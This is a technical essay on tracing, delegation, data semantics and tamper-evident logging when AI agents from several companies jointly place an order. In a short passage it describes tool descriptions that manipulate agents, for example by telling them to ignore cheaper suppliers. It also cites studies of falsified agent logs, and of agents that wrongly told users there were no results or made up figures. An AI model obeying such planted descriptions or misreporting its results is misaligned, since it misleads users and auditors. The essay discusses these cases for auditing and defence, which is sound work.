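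The Common Information Model reads the delegation from a field that the gateway filled in, so its design guarantees a perfect score on both measures. The score also covers only events that passed through a gateway, which were about 80 percent of tool calls in the simulation.

The experiment's designers chose these settings as a stress test. The results show how guesses fail under them, but can't show how often real companies' delegations are split this way.

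Mishra and Sharad also ran the same workflows on a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes, or 72 percent. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to answer. Searches ran at about the same speed but were simpler to write. By the engineers' own count, common questions took 5 to 14 steps to answer with ordinary logs and 1 to 3 with delegation IDs.

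This looks worthwhile for a company with its own agents and tools. The main cost is storage, and routing calls through a gateway is ordinary engineering.

### Three companies without a common gateway

The glove order is harder because no single gateway covers A, B and C. Each company could run its own, but C's gateway cannot confirm the identity of A's purchasing manager. It can only check that the call came from B.

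A's gateway could issue the delegation ID, and B and C could copy it into their records. That would make searching easy, but C would store an ID it can't verify. Alternatively, each company could issue its own ID and record the caller's ID as the parent. Each company would then vouch only for what it saw, but, as with restarted traces, only B's log would connect C's order to A's manager.

A signed grant would avoid both problems. Company A would sign a statement of what company B's agent may do, B would present it to company C with the order, and C could check the signature before sending anything. All three companies would have to agree on what such a statement contains and whose signatures to accept. Standards for agent identity are meant to settle this.

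### Linking an agent to a responsible party

Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets users give one app permission to read their data in another without sharing a password. The app receives a token, which it presents with each request as proof of permission.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens for agents. The first is the ordinary login token that identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person allowed.

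These checks go through an identity provider, an organisation that confirms who the user is. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, signed statements that people or agents can present without always going back to one provider. A holder can reveal only the facts that a service needs. But developers would have to rebuild functions that existing login systems provide, such as cancelling a token.

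Agents often act with the user's own access, so the service's log looks exactly as it would if the user had done everything personally. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this impersonation and recommends that agents use tokens that name both the user and the agent. Every log entry could then show who gave permission and which agent used it.

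Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. They also require that the language model never see the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft as a basis for its own.

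Both proposals put the user's identity in the token's `sub` field. For the agent's identity, South suggests `act` or `azp`, while Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`.

### Authority that passes through several agents

A token that names one user and one agent covers A's purchasing agent but not B's agent, which acts for A's manager through A's agent. C needs to know the whole chain, and that each agent passed on no more authority than it had. Engineers call this narrowing of authority attenuation.

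Suppose the manager lets A's agent spend €500 per order on supplies, and A's agent lets B's agent spend €100 on gloves. C charges €4 a pack, so 20 packs cost €80 and 200 packs cost €800. Records of these permissions help to settle a dispute, and they could also have prevented this one. If C had been able to see them, its software would have rejected the order for 200 packs because it exceeded the €100 limit for B's agent.

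OAuth has an extension that can list earlier agents in a chain. According to WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, the standard requires a service to ignore these names when it decides whether to allow a request. WorkOS, which sells login software, considers this a serious weakness. It is a serious weakness for preventing misuse, but an investigator could still read the names in C's log afterwards.

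Newer drafts are meant to make the chain verifiable. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a token field for a signed series of delegation events. *The agent:// Protocol* (Narvaneni and Ravi, 2026) defines a delegation chain as an ordered list of agent identifiers in signed fields. A list of identifiers would show that A's agent brought in B's agent, but not that A's agent set a limit of €100.

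South describes two ways to narrow authority. A's agent can ask a central server for a more limited token to give to B, which keeps one organisation in control but adds a delay at each step. Or it can use a type of token that the holder can restrict without contacting anyone. These tokens suit agents that meet on the open web, but they are hard to cancel once several agents have passed them on.

Payment protocols attach authority to a particular purchase. South explains that in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs one mandate for the general instruction and another for the specific basket of goods. *Provable Authority* (2026) notes that the protocol ties these mandates to the contents of the transaction. If A had signed for 20 packs, an order for 200 would not match the mandate, but the mandate would not settle a disagreement about units.

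*Provable Authority* proposes checking each purchase against the organisation's own record of which employees and agents may approve what. The check would cover total spending as well as each transaction. Otherwise, B's agent could spend €900 by placing ten orders of €90, each within its €100 limit.

### What a valid chain leaves open

The hardest part may be the first contact between organisations that have not dealt with each other before. A2A's agent cards don't solve this, because companies write their own and, according to *AI Identity* (2026), no third party confirms what a card states about an agent's model or behaviour.

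Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, distinguishes obtaining a company's public key from establishing that the key belongs to that company. C can obtain A's public key, the data it needs to check A's signatures, through ordinary internet infrastructure. Establishing that the key belongs to A is harder and requires an initial act of trust, which Reece argues no technical mechanism can remove. After that, C can recognise A on later orders without repeating this step.

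Reece also wants C to check a grant without contacting A each time, because contacting A would slow down orders and reveal every use of the grant to A's servers. Checking without A makes cancellation harder. If A withdraws the grant at 10:00 and C last updated its list of cancelled grants at 9:30, C may still accept an order at 10:05. Reece proposes a maximum age for the list. With a limit of 15 minutes, C would have refused the order until it had a newer list. South suggests also limiting how many times an agent can use a grant, which caps the damage if cancellation comes late.

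B's agent works for many customers, so A's withdrawal should not shut it off from the others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent grant is still valid. Because the agent is shared, C might also correctly establish that it may place orders and still charge the gloves to the wrong customer. Reece therefore requires two checks, one on what the agent may do and one on what the customer behind the request is entitled to.

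Large purchases may need a person's approval at the time of purchase. Reece would tie each approval to the exact action and allow it to be used only once, so a manager's approval of 20 packs could not cover 200. Such an approval proves what the system submitted for approval, but not that the manager read it.

Finally, an agent might not use the authority in its token. If B's agent also had a saved login for A's account with C, it could use that login to place the order. A's signed grant would still be genuine, but the purchase would not have relied on it. Companies can prevent this only by giving agents no other means of access, which no token format can enforce.

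### Missing standards or missing agreement

Some of the engineers behind these proposals think the necessary standards already exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, whose author also co-wrote the draft from Kasselman and colleagues, describes an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, and criticises new proposals for repeatedly reinventing things such as token formats.

This is largely right for agents that stay within one company, where South also finds that existing OAuth systems work well. Between companies, Reece finds no widely deployed mechanism that lets an organisation independently check a chain of permissions granted elsewhere, each narrower than the last, and also handles cancellation and produces records that the participants can combine. According to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), there is also no standard for a portable audit trail showing which agent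 used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation.

That draft proposes to fill the gaps by combining existing standards, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation now exist, and they combine those standards differently. C can check A's grant only if A, B and C have all chosen the same combination.

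## What self-describing data is and why protocols depend on it

With linked traces, shared field names and a signed grant, the three companies could find out who ordered the gloves and on whose authority. They might still not discover why 200 packs arrived, because the cause was a missing unit. The text of A's request to B asked for 20 packs. B's agent entered 20 in the `quantity` field of C's ordering tool, which has no field for the unit. C sells these gloves in cartons of ten packs, so its system created an order for 20 cartons and its warehouse sent 200 packs.

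| Span | What happened | Recorded quantity | What the number counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a2` | A's agent sends the task to B | 20 | Packs |
| `b1` | B's agent carries out the task | 20 | Packs |
| `b3` | B's agent calls C's ordering tool | 20 | Packs |
| `c1` | C's server handles the call | 20 | Cartons |
| `c2` | C's system creates the order | 20 | Cartons |

None of the companies' quantity fields contained the information in the last column. The number stayed the same throughout, but its meaning changed between `b3` and `c1`. An investigator looking for the step where the number changed won't find one, and more detailed tracing would only record "20" more times.

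If B had recorded "20 packs" and C had recorded "20 cartons of 10 packs", a short program could have compared 20 with 20 × 10 and found the mismatch. If B had run it on C's reply before the goods left the warehouse, B's agent could have changed the order to two cartons.

### What makes data self-describing

Self-describing data includes or points to a machine-readable description of its structure, meaning, units and origin. C's record of the order isn't self-describing, although it is machine-readable, uses a standard file format and has documentation.

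A record that gives `quantity` as 20 is machine-readable because a program can pick out the name and the number. *The Machine-Interpretable Standards Ecosystem* (Simonis, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for location data, proposes that data should also be "machine-interpretable", so that software can use its meaning and the rules that apply to it. One of its examples is the date "03/04/25". Any program can read it, but it means 3 April 2025 in most of Europe, 4 March 2025 in the United States and 25 April 2003 in Japan. Similarly, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one system gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and another expected newton-seconds. The two units differ by a factor of about 4.45, and nothing in the data showed which was used.

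The file format is JSON, which both MCP and A2A use. JSON has rules about where brackets, commas and quotation marks go, but none about what a field called `quantity` counts.

C documents the carton size in its catalogue, where a buyer at B could have looked it up. But neither the tool nor the order points to the catalogue, so B's agent had no reason to open it.

The next table builds up C's record one stage at a time.

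| Stage | Record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Bare value | `20` | What the number is about |
| Named field | `quantity: 20` | Which other values the field allows, such as 2.5 or "twenty" |
| Typed field | `quantity: 20`, a whole number above zero | What it counts |
| Unit | `quantity: 20`, `unit: carton` | How many packs a carton holds |
| Shared definition | The same, with a link to an entry that defines this carton as 10 packs | Who wrote the entry, and whether it applied at the time |
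| Origin and date | The same, with C as the source and the date of its catalogue | Whether the entry is true |

The word "carton" would have alerted B to the problem, but B would have needed its definition to work out the right order. The record doesn't have to contain the whole definition, since a million orders can point to the same entry.

The date matters because a value can be clear but no longer true. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a pricing agent whose data source still shows $49.99 the day after the company raised the price to $59.99. The agent quotes the old price, and the company loses $10 on every unit it sells. The paper recommends a data contract, a file of rules that software checks before an agent sees the data. The example contract requires a price above zero, one of three currency codes, and a successful refresh within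 the past 24 hours. The refresh rule would catch a data feed that stopped working last week, but if the price changed an hour after the last refresh, the old price would still pass for another 23 hours.

### Delivering a value without its meaning

Every protocol in the glove order worked, and all three companies logged their values correctly. C's server even checked that `quantity` was a whole number, but none of these steps required anyone to know what was being counted.

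Other agent protocols have the same gap. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 18 of them handle delivery, syntax and meaning. Most handle delivery and syntax increasingly well but do little to help agents clarify a request or confirm that they interpret it in the same way. In the paper's example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask whether the customer meant the one in Illinois or Massachusetts. Developers who want their agents to ask such questions usually have to build this into prompts or other software around the protocol.

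C's tool could still have used MCP's "input required" reply to ask B's agent whether the number meant packs or cartons. But C's developers would first have had to notice the ambiguity, and then they could have just added a field for the unit.

Protocols can therefore carry messages without self-describing data, but they don't define what the values in those messages mean. So the companies need self-describing data if they want to use the messages later to explain what happened.

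### What current formats describe

To offer its ordering tool over MCP, C has to publish an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types in a language called JSON Schema. A schema for the tool's results is optional. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that publishes one must return results that fit it, and clients should check that they do.

JSON Schema has standard keywords for types, ranges and lists of allowed values, but not for units. Developers tend to put the unit in the description, which is prose for the model to read. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents a weather tool that returns a number called `temperature`, with the description "Temperature in celsius". Software that checks results against this schema would accept 72 even if the tool had returned Fahrenheit by mistake. An example in *Structured Output*, MCP's guide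 for Python developers, takes its schema from the code's return type, a whole number, and also leaves the unit, "whole degrees Celsius", to the description.

In one of the Model Context Protocol's examples for Ruby developers, the caller of a tool may choose `celsius` or `fahrenheit`, but the tool returns the temperature as a number without a unit. An investigator who found a logged temperature of 40 would have to look up the request to learn whether the day was very hot or rather cold. If the caller didn't choose a unit, only the tool's source code shows that the default is Celsius.

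C can avoid this with the tools it already has. It could add a required argument called `unit` that accepts only `pack` or `carton`, and its server could reject any order without one. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed tool schemas to use every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, so C could also require any order in cartons to include the carton size.

A2A's agent cards describe agents in more detail than the data those agents exchange. A card lists each skill with a name, a prose description and the media types it accepts, such as JSON or plain text. A could learn from B's card that the sourcing agent accepts JSON, but not which fields an order should have or what they count. AGNTCY's agent records also include their authors and date, and they take skill names from a shared list so that software can search for agents with a particular skill. But a shared name for the skill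 of buying supplies doesn't specify what the quantity in an order counts.

JSON-LD, a W3C standard, adds an `@context` block that links each field name in the data to the web address of its definition. C's `quantity` and a German supplier's `menge` could then point to the same concept. Many websites combine JSON-LD with Schema.org, a public vocabulary for products, events and other common subjects. Schema.org's `QuantitativeValue` type has fields for a value and its unit, and C could fill in the unit with the United Nations trade code for a carton. That code doesn't include the carton's size, so C would have to add it separately.

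PROV, a standard the W3C published in 2013, describes where data came from. It links a piece of data to the activity that produced it, the data that activity used, and the person, organisation or software responsible. C could use it to connect the carton size to a particular edition of its catalogue. PROV has no vocabulary for units, so even a complete PROV record could leave it unclear which unit a value of 20 is in.

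The OGC proposal would turn each standard into a package of schemas, links to definitions, rules that software can run, and automatically tested examples. Software would generate the human-readable document from the package, so the two would stay consistent. An industry could narrow a general standard into a "profile". For example, medical suppliers could make pack size compulsory in a general order format, and any system that reads the general format could still process their orders. Public registers would list all the packages and profiles.

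| Format | What it covers | What it leaves to prose |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool schemas | Names, types and allowed values; a last-modified date on some results | Usually units; shared definitions |
| A2A agent cards | The agent's provider, version and skills; accepted media types | The fields in a request, and their units and meaning |
| AGNTCY agent records | Shared names for skills; the record's authors and date | The meaning of the data that agents exchange |
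| JSON-LD with Schema.org | Names, units and links to definitions | Details that the vocabulary lacks, and the wording of the definitions |
| PROV | Origin and date | Units and the meaning of values |
| OGC proposal | Every stage, on paper | The wording of the definitions |

Simonis and colleagues present their plan as a proposal for discussion. The underlying technologies are mature, but the tools for generating readable documents from the packages still need a lot of investment. They also acknowledge that after more than 15 years of work on INSPIRE, a European directive on sharing geospatial data, differences between countries' formats still hinder data sharing. Unlike INSPIRE, which is legally binding, the OGC scheme would be voluntary.

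### Earlier attempts to agree on meaning

Researchers worked on shared meaning for software agents long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, designed a language in which each message had a formal type, such as a request or a statement of fact. Messages could also name an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), the ontology field was only a label, and agents with different ontologies had no way to reconcile them. Petrova and colleagues report that in an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that followed the standards needed further agreements before they could work together.

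The Semantic Web, which Tim Berners-Lee and others proposed in 2001, shifted the effort from messages to data. Website owners would annotate their pages with machine-readable facts, and personal agents would reason over them to arrange, for example, a medical appointment. By 2006, Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea was still largely unrealised. Petrova and colleagues mainly blame incentives, because annotation was expensive and no business model paid for it. Reasoning software also coped badly with the errors and contradictions on real websites.

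Part of the idea survived in Schema.org, whose annotations were on more than 31 percent of web pages by 2016. Site owners had a practical reason to add them, since search engines use them to display details such as prices and ratings. Schema.org is also much simpler than the ontologies that came before it.

Owners of MCP tools may have a similar incentive. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between servers that did the same job. The models picked the server with a well-written description 72 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent. A supplier that wants orders from agents therefore has a good reason to describe its tools clearly, a reason most website owners in 2001 lacked.

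### Can language models infer the meaning?

Petrova and colleagues argue that language models have made much of this annotation unnecessary. A model has learned from ordinary text what people usually mean by "quantity" or "carton", so it can interpret a plain description without a formal definition. If that works well enough, companies can avoid the annotation work that held back the Semantic Web.

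*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) supports part of this argument. It tested how agents cope when researchers rename or regroup tools without changing what the tools do. Earlier models often chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. Three of the newer models, two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B, almost never made this mistake.

Models also handle unfamiliar terms well if someone has written them down. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on ordinary search tasks using commercial data services. When such a service doesn't recognise a search term, it may return an empty list instead of an error, which looks the same as a search with no matches. This happened in only 9 of 178 attempts for two fields whose descriptions listed the accepted terms in prose. On another service, the models correctly used language codes such as `en` and `fr`, although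 the documentation listed no values.

They did much worse with a field for a person's department. Its description gave one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example, and all 88 attempts failed. One model looking for information security staff tried "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term was `it`. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

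The agents rarely recovered by themselves. They tried a different value in 11 of the 94 tasks that ended with an empty result, and none of those retries succeeded. In 41 percent of the 94 tasks, the agent wrongly told the user that there were no matches, and in 12 percent it made up a figure.

All 88 failures involve one field on one service, and tests on two other companies' services produced no empty results of this kind. The team has ties to Monid, whose platform it used for the tests, though it has released its data and a record of every call. The experiment shows that every model tested can fail this way, but not how common the failure is.

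It also suggests a limit to inference. Models can use common knowledge and the description, but they can't deduce a private fact that nobody has told them, such as how many packs C puts in a carton. They may not ask for it either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, cites a 2024 study in which models tended to invent plausible values when a request lacked necessary details.

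A capable agent might still notice something odd, since C's bill for the gloves would have been €800 instead of €80. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 10 models would notice such errors in nine real e-commerce workflows. They replaced one correct value in the agent's history with a plausible wrong one and let the agent continue.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed, lowest to highest model |
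|---|---|
| The correct value | 72–83% |
| An obvious failure, such as an error message | 51–56% |
| A plausible wrong value | 28–40% |

The models noticed the wrong value in only 21 to 34 percent of cases. Newer models may well do better. But the test was easier than the glove order in one respect, because an agent could get the correct value by calling the original tool again, whereas C's tool would have returned "20" every time. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of the test because an agent can't recognise one without some evidence of its age.

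The models completed more tasks after an obvious failure than after a plausible wrong value. This is a reason for a tool to reject an order without a unit rather than accept it and let the agent guess.

A schema doesn't make an agent's decisions correct, however. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same information about its tools either in prose or as a schema. The schema reduced malformed calls but not calls that were valid but unsuitable for the task. This is weak evidence, since they tested only one very small model, which completed none of the tasks. *SilentProbe* gives a clearer example, in which a car-sales service described the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts. The search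 returned plausible results, so nothing revealed that the agent had changed the request. Adding the missing code to the schema fixed this, but a schema that lists only some of the accepted codes could cause the same problem.

Models can therefore infer the meaning of most ordinary words, and companies don't need a formal ontology for them. Better models will probably also keep making fewer mistakes with the form of a call. But C still has to supply its carton size, which takes only a line or two in its schema.

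### Wrong, outdated and malicious descriptions

A description helps only if it is accurate, and many are not. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 (32 percent) gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 left out what the tool returns. They attribute this to developers who write the code first and the description last. If C's developers had labelled the field "number of packs" while the warehouse counted cartons, B's agent would have had even more reason to order 20.

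Automatic checks would not have caught this. Simonis and colleagues argue that explicit declarations let an agent validate its interpretation instead of guessing, which is true of anything the rules cover. Software can reject an order in cartons that lacks a carton size, but it can't tell whether a stated size is correct. OpenTelemetry's Weaver has the same limitation.

Descriptions also go out of date. MCP lets clients keep a copy of a server's tool list for a limited time (five minutes in the specification's example). If C switched from packs to cartons during that time, B's agent could place an order under the old description. Months later, an investigator might not be able to tell which description the agent had used, because a tool definition has no standard field for a version or date. B can avoid this second problem by saving a copy of the definition with each order.

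A dishonest supplier could also use its description to manipulate agents, by exaggerating what its tool does or adding an instruction to ignore cheaper suppliers. The preference for well-written descriptions that Wang and colleagues measured rewards accurate suppliers, but it could also reward persuasive ones. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) unless they come from a trusted server. The same caution makes sense for descriptions. A field that accepts only `pack` or `carton` leaves less room for manipulation than prose does, though a supplier could still lie about the carton size.

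### One definition, two readings

Companies can honestly use the same definition and still get different results. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran use "revenue" as an example of a term whose local meaning employees know. Employees know, for instance, whether the figure already excludes returned goods and when the financial year starts, but an agent from another company doesn't.

Suppose two sellers link their monthly revenue to the same definition, "sales minus returned goods". In January, each sells goods worth €100,000 and its customers send back €8,000 worth, of which €3,000 worth arrives in February. The seller that subtracts returns when customers post them reports €92,000. The seller that waits until they arrive reports €95,000. Both follow the definition, and a program that checks the format would accept both figures. But an agent that compared the sellers would wrongly conclude that one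 had earned more than the other.

A more precise definition would fix this case but might not cover the next one, such as a parcel that gets lost on its way back. Worked examples, like the tested ones in the OGC proposal, are often more useful. If the definition included January's sales and the expected answer, each seller could check its own software against that answer. C could likewise have published a sample order for its ordering tool, in which 20 packs results in two cartons. B's developers could then have tested their agent before it bought any gloves.

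## How far organisations can trust and disclose each other's records

Suppose company A complains about the gloves, and company C replies with a trace in OpenTelemetry's format. A's staff can read every field, but they can't tell whether C recorded what really happened or left something out. C may also have good reasons to withhold the trace, which contains prices and other business details. A common format doesn't settle whether a record is true, whether it is complete or who may see it. Completeness and confidentiality can conflict, because a more complete record usually reveals more about the business.

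### Sealing a record

Companies can at least make later changes to a record easy to detect. The main tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing a single character in the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Company B's log of the glove order could look like this, with invented four-digit hashes (real ones often have 64 digits):

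| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks for 20 packs | none | `3f9a` |
| 2 | B's agent calls C's ordering tool with `quantity: 20` | `3f9a` | `b07c` |
| 3 | B's agent completes the task | `b07c` | `51e8` |

Suppose someone at B later changes entry 2 to "20 packs", so that the mistake looks like C's.

1. The hash of entry 2 changes from `b07c` to `e2d4`.
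2. Entry 3 still contains `b07c`, so anyone who checks the chain finds a mismatch.
3. To hide this, the employee writes `e2d4` into entry 3, whose own hash then changes from `51e8` to `94a1`.
4. The chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept the old final hash, `51e8`, can show that B rewrote it.

B therefore has to give the final hash to an outsider, such as A or a public log, as soon as the task ends. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, allows for such an outside copy. It also lets a company delete the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the chain, which helps if it has to erase a customer's details. The basic technique is well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and notes that a related method already works at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for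 websites' security certificates.

A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the log. B creates it with a private key that only B holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. B needs to sign only the final hash, because that hash depends on all three entries. B still has to give the hash to an outsider, because B could also sign the altered chain.

### Signed but false

In the federated audit that Reid and colleagues propose, A would sign spans `a1` and `a2` of the glove order, B would sign `b1` to `b3`, and C would sign `c1` and `c2`. An investigator could then join the segments and see which company had committed to which account. If the companies had exchanged hashes at the time, the investigator could also check that no company had changed its account since, including after seeing the others' records.

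The signatures don't show that any account is true, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making an agent's harness falsify its log. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop, and it usually also writes the log. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because the entries were already false when the harness sealed them. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

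Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting false records either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a panel of people whether anyone had altered them. The model that best told altered records from originals flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the originals. The people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. Better models might notice more of the clumsy edits, but a false log can be perfectly consistent and contain no sign that it is false.

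### What a counterparty's record adds

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record, which they kept outside the harness. It contained all messages to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. Their software compared the two records and looked for entries that appeared in only one. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and the results assume that whoever runs the second record is honest. But the method needs only a separate writer who sees the same events, and each trading partner already fills that role for the other.

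B and C should both have a copy of the call to C's ordering tool. If B's log contains "20 packs" and C's contains only "20", an investigator knows that one of them is wrong, but not which. If B signs each order before sending it and C keeps the signed copy, the investigator can tell, because neither company can add or remove "packs" afterwards without being detected.

A counterparty's record covers only what passed between the two companies. C has no copy of B's comparison of sellers (`b2`), and B has no copy of the order in C's warehouse system (`c2`). Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. For example, the provider of B's language model may have its own copy of `b2`. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. The delivery firm's record of the parcel's weight might be enough to show that 200 packs left C's warehouse.

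Matching records can still be wrong. B and C could agree on a false story at A's expense. They could also both honestly record "20" but mean different things by it, as they did with the gloves. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating harm caused by agents, would require independent records from different organisations before an investigator names a responsible party. This rule is sensible for serious accusations, but many disputes would never meet it.

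### Missing records

If A's investigator finds no entry for B's call in C's log, the investigator cannot tell why from the log alone. The call may never have arrived, C may have kept only a sample of its traces, C's software may have failed to save the entry, or someone may have deleted it.

Software often loses records even when nobody is dishonest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that Dai and colleagues tested without modification, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

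*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that hashes and signatures can't establish that a log is complete. Suppose B's agent places one order with C in one possible history, and in another also places a second order that B leaves out of its log. B's log is identical in both histories, and all its hashes and signatures are valid. Someone who reads only this log can't tell which history occurred, so they can't establish that the log is complete. Confirming that B logged everything requires a record that B doesn't control, such as C's own list of orders from B. If that list includes even one order that B's log should contain but doesn't, the log is incomplete.

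Numbering the messages makes some gaps visible. If B numbers its calls to C and C's log goes from 4118 to 4120, call 4119 is missing from the log. Sardianos and colleagues have separate software assign the numbers, so that an agent can't delete a record and renumber the rest. Between companies, B can include the number in the call so that both sides log it. A gap shows up only when the next call arrives, so the latest record can still go missing unnoticed. Numbering also doesn't reveal calls that bypass the numbered channel.

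A receipt gives the sender evidence that doesn't depend on the receiver's log. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request, rather than the company running the agent, signs the receipt. With a signed receipt from C, B could prove that the call had arrived even if C's log were empty. If the receipt had also included C's interpretation, "20 cartons of 10 packs", B's agent could have caught the mistake before the gloves left the warehouse. A missing receipt is ambiguous, however, because either the call or the receipt may have been lost.

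Records should also allow a fact to be marked as unknown. An empty field can mean that the fact doesn't apply, that nobody recorded it, or that the company is withholding it, and a standard could give each case its own value. A could then mark the model provider as unknown in its span for the task it sent to B, where OpenTelemetry requires a name that A can only guess.

Investigators also need an "unknown" verdict. Zhao and colleagues class a claim about an agent as supported, contradicted or undecidable, and ask the auditor to name the missing record when a claim is undecidable. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves certain emails before its agent sends them. The agent's signed log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The missing entry does not prove misconduct, since a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues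 therefore call the fourth email undecidable and suggest that the gateway record which program sends each email.

Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before their agents start work, companies publish a signed statement of what they will and won't record. After a complaint, C could then no longer claim that it had never logged incoming orders.

A log entry can also be of little use because it lacks detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a log records an action and whether it has enough detail to reconstruct that action. If C's log shows a call to `place_order` but not the quantity, A can't investigate the call. Companies often leave out such details because they are sensitive.

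### What telemetry gives away

A full trace of the glove order would reveal much more than the cause of the mistake.

| Data in the trace | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| The model's instructions | B's rules for choosing suppliers |
| Messages to and from the model | Rival sellers' offers, and anything confidential in A's request |
| Arguments of the tool call | The delivery address and the name of the person at A who receives the goods |
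| Result of the tool call | The price C charges B, and so B's margin |
| Server addresses | That B buys from C |
| Number and times of the spans | How much business B does, and when |

The last two rows need no message content. A competitor that saw only addresses and times could work out who B's suppliers are.

OpenTelemetry tells developers not to record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default, and gives storage costs, regulation and access control as reasons. Users can choose to put this content directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing or for storage that complies with privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference in the span, so that engineers can see the trace without seeing the customer's messages. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not yet agreed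 on a common format for these references, so an investigator might not know how to follow the ones in another company's records.

The default is right for privacy but makes disputes harder to resolve. It omits the tool's arguments and the tool definitions that B's agent received, and those definitions would show whether C had mentioned a unit. Storing this content separately from the trace is the best compromise for purchases. It can also preserve content when sampling discards the trace, because OpenTelemetry's design still passes the content to the store.

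The `baggage` header, which travels with the request from company to company, carries a different risk. If A's developers add the purchase's €500 spending limit for A's own systems to use, B may pass it on to C, which would learn how much A is prepared to pay. The header is also unsigned plain text, so C can't tell whether B changed the figure. A should remove anything confidential from the header before a request leaves the company.

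Deleting names from a trace is often not enough to make it safe to share. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) considers an agent that returns the wrong customer's records. To find the fault, an engineer has to compare the customer in the request with the customer in the result. Deleting both names prevents this comparison, yet an identifier may survive in encoded form elsewhere in the trace. Replacing names with pseudonyms preserves the comparison, but in one of the workflows tested it also made traces easier to link to each other. Before sharing a cleaned trace, companies should test what an outsider can still infer from it.

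### Four ways to share records

*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between companies' agents, examines one commercial case in which confidentiality between the parties, A, B and C, limits what a shared record can contain. They could set that limit in four places.

| Arrangement | What A learns | What B learns | What C learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full export | That C counted cartons; also C's price to B and rival sellers' offers | A's internal approvals; C's stock and dispatch data | A's spending limits; rival sellers' offers |
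| Shared metadata only | That B called C's tool and every step reported success | The order and timing of steps at A and C | That the purchase began at A |
| Answers to agreed queries | That C counted cartons, if the companies agreed on a question about units | The same answer | Which order A is asking about |
| Release after an incident | Nothing until there is a complaint, then the entries for this order | The same | The same |

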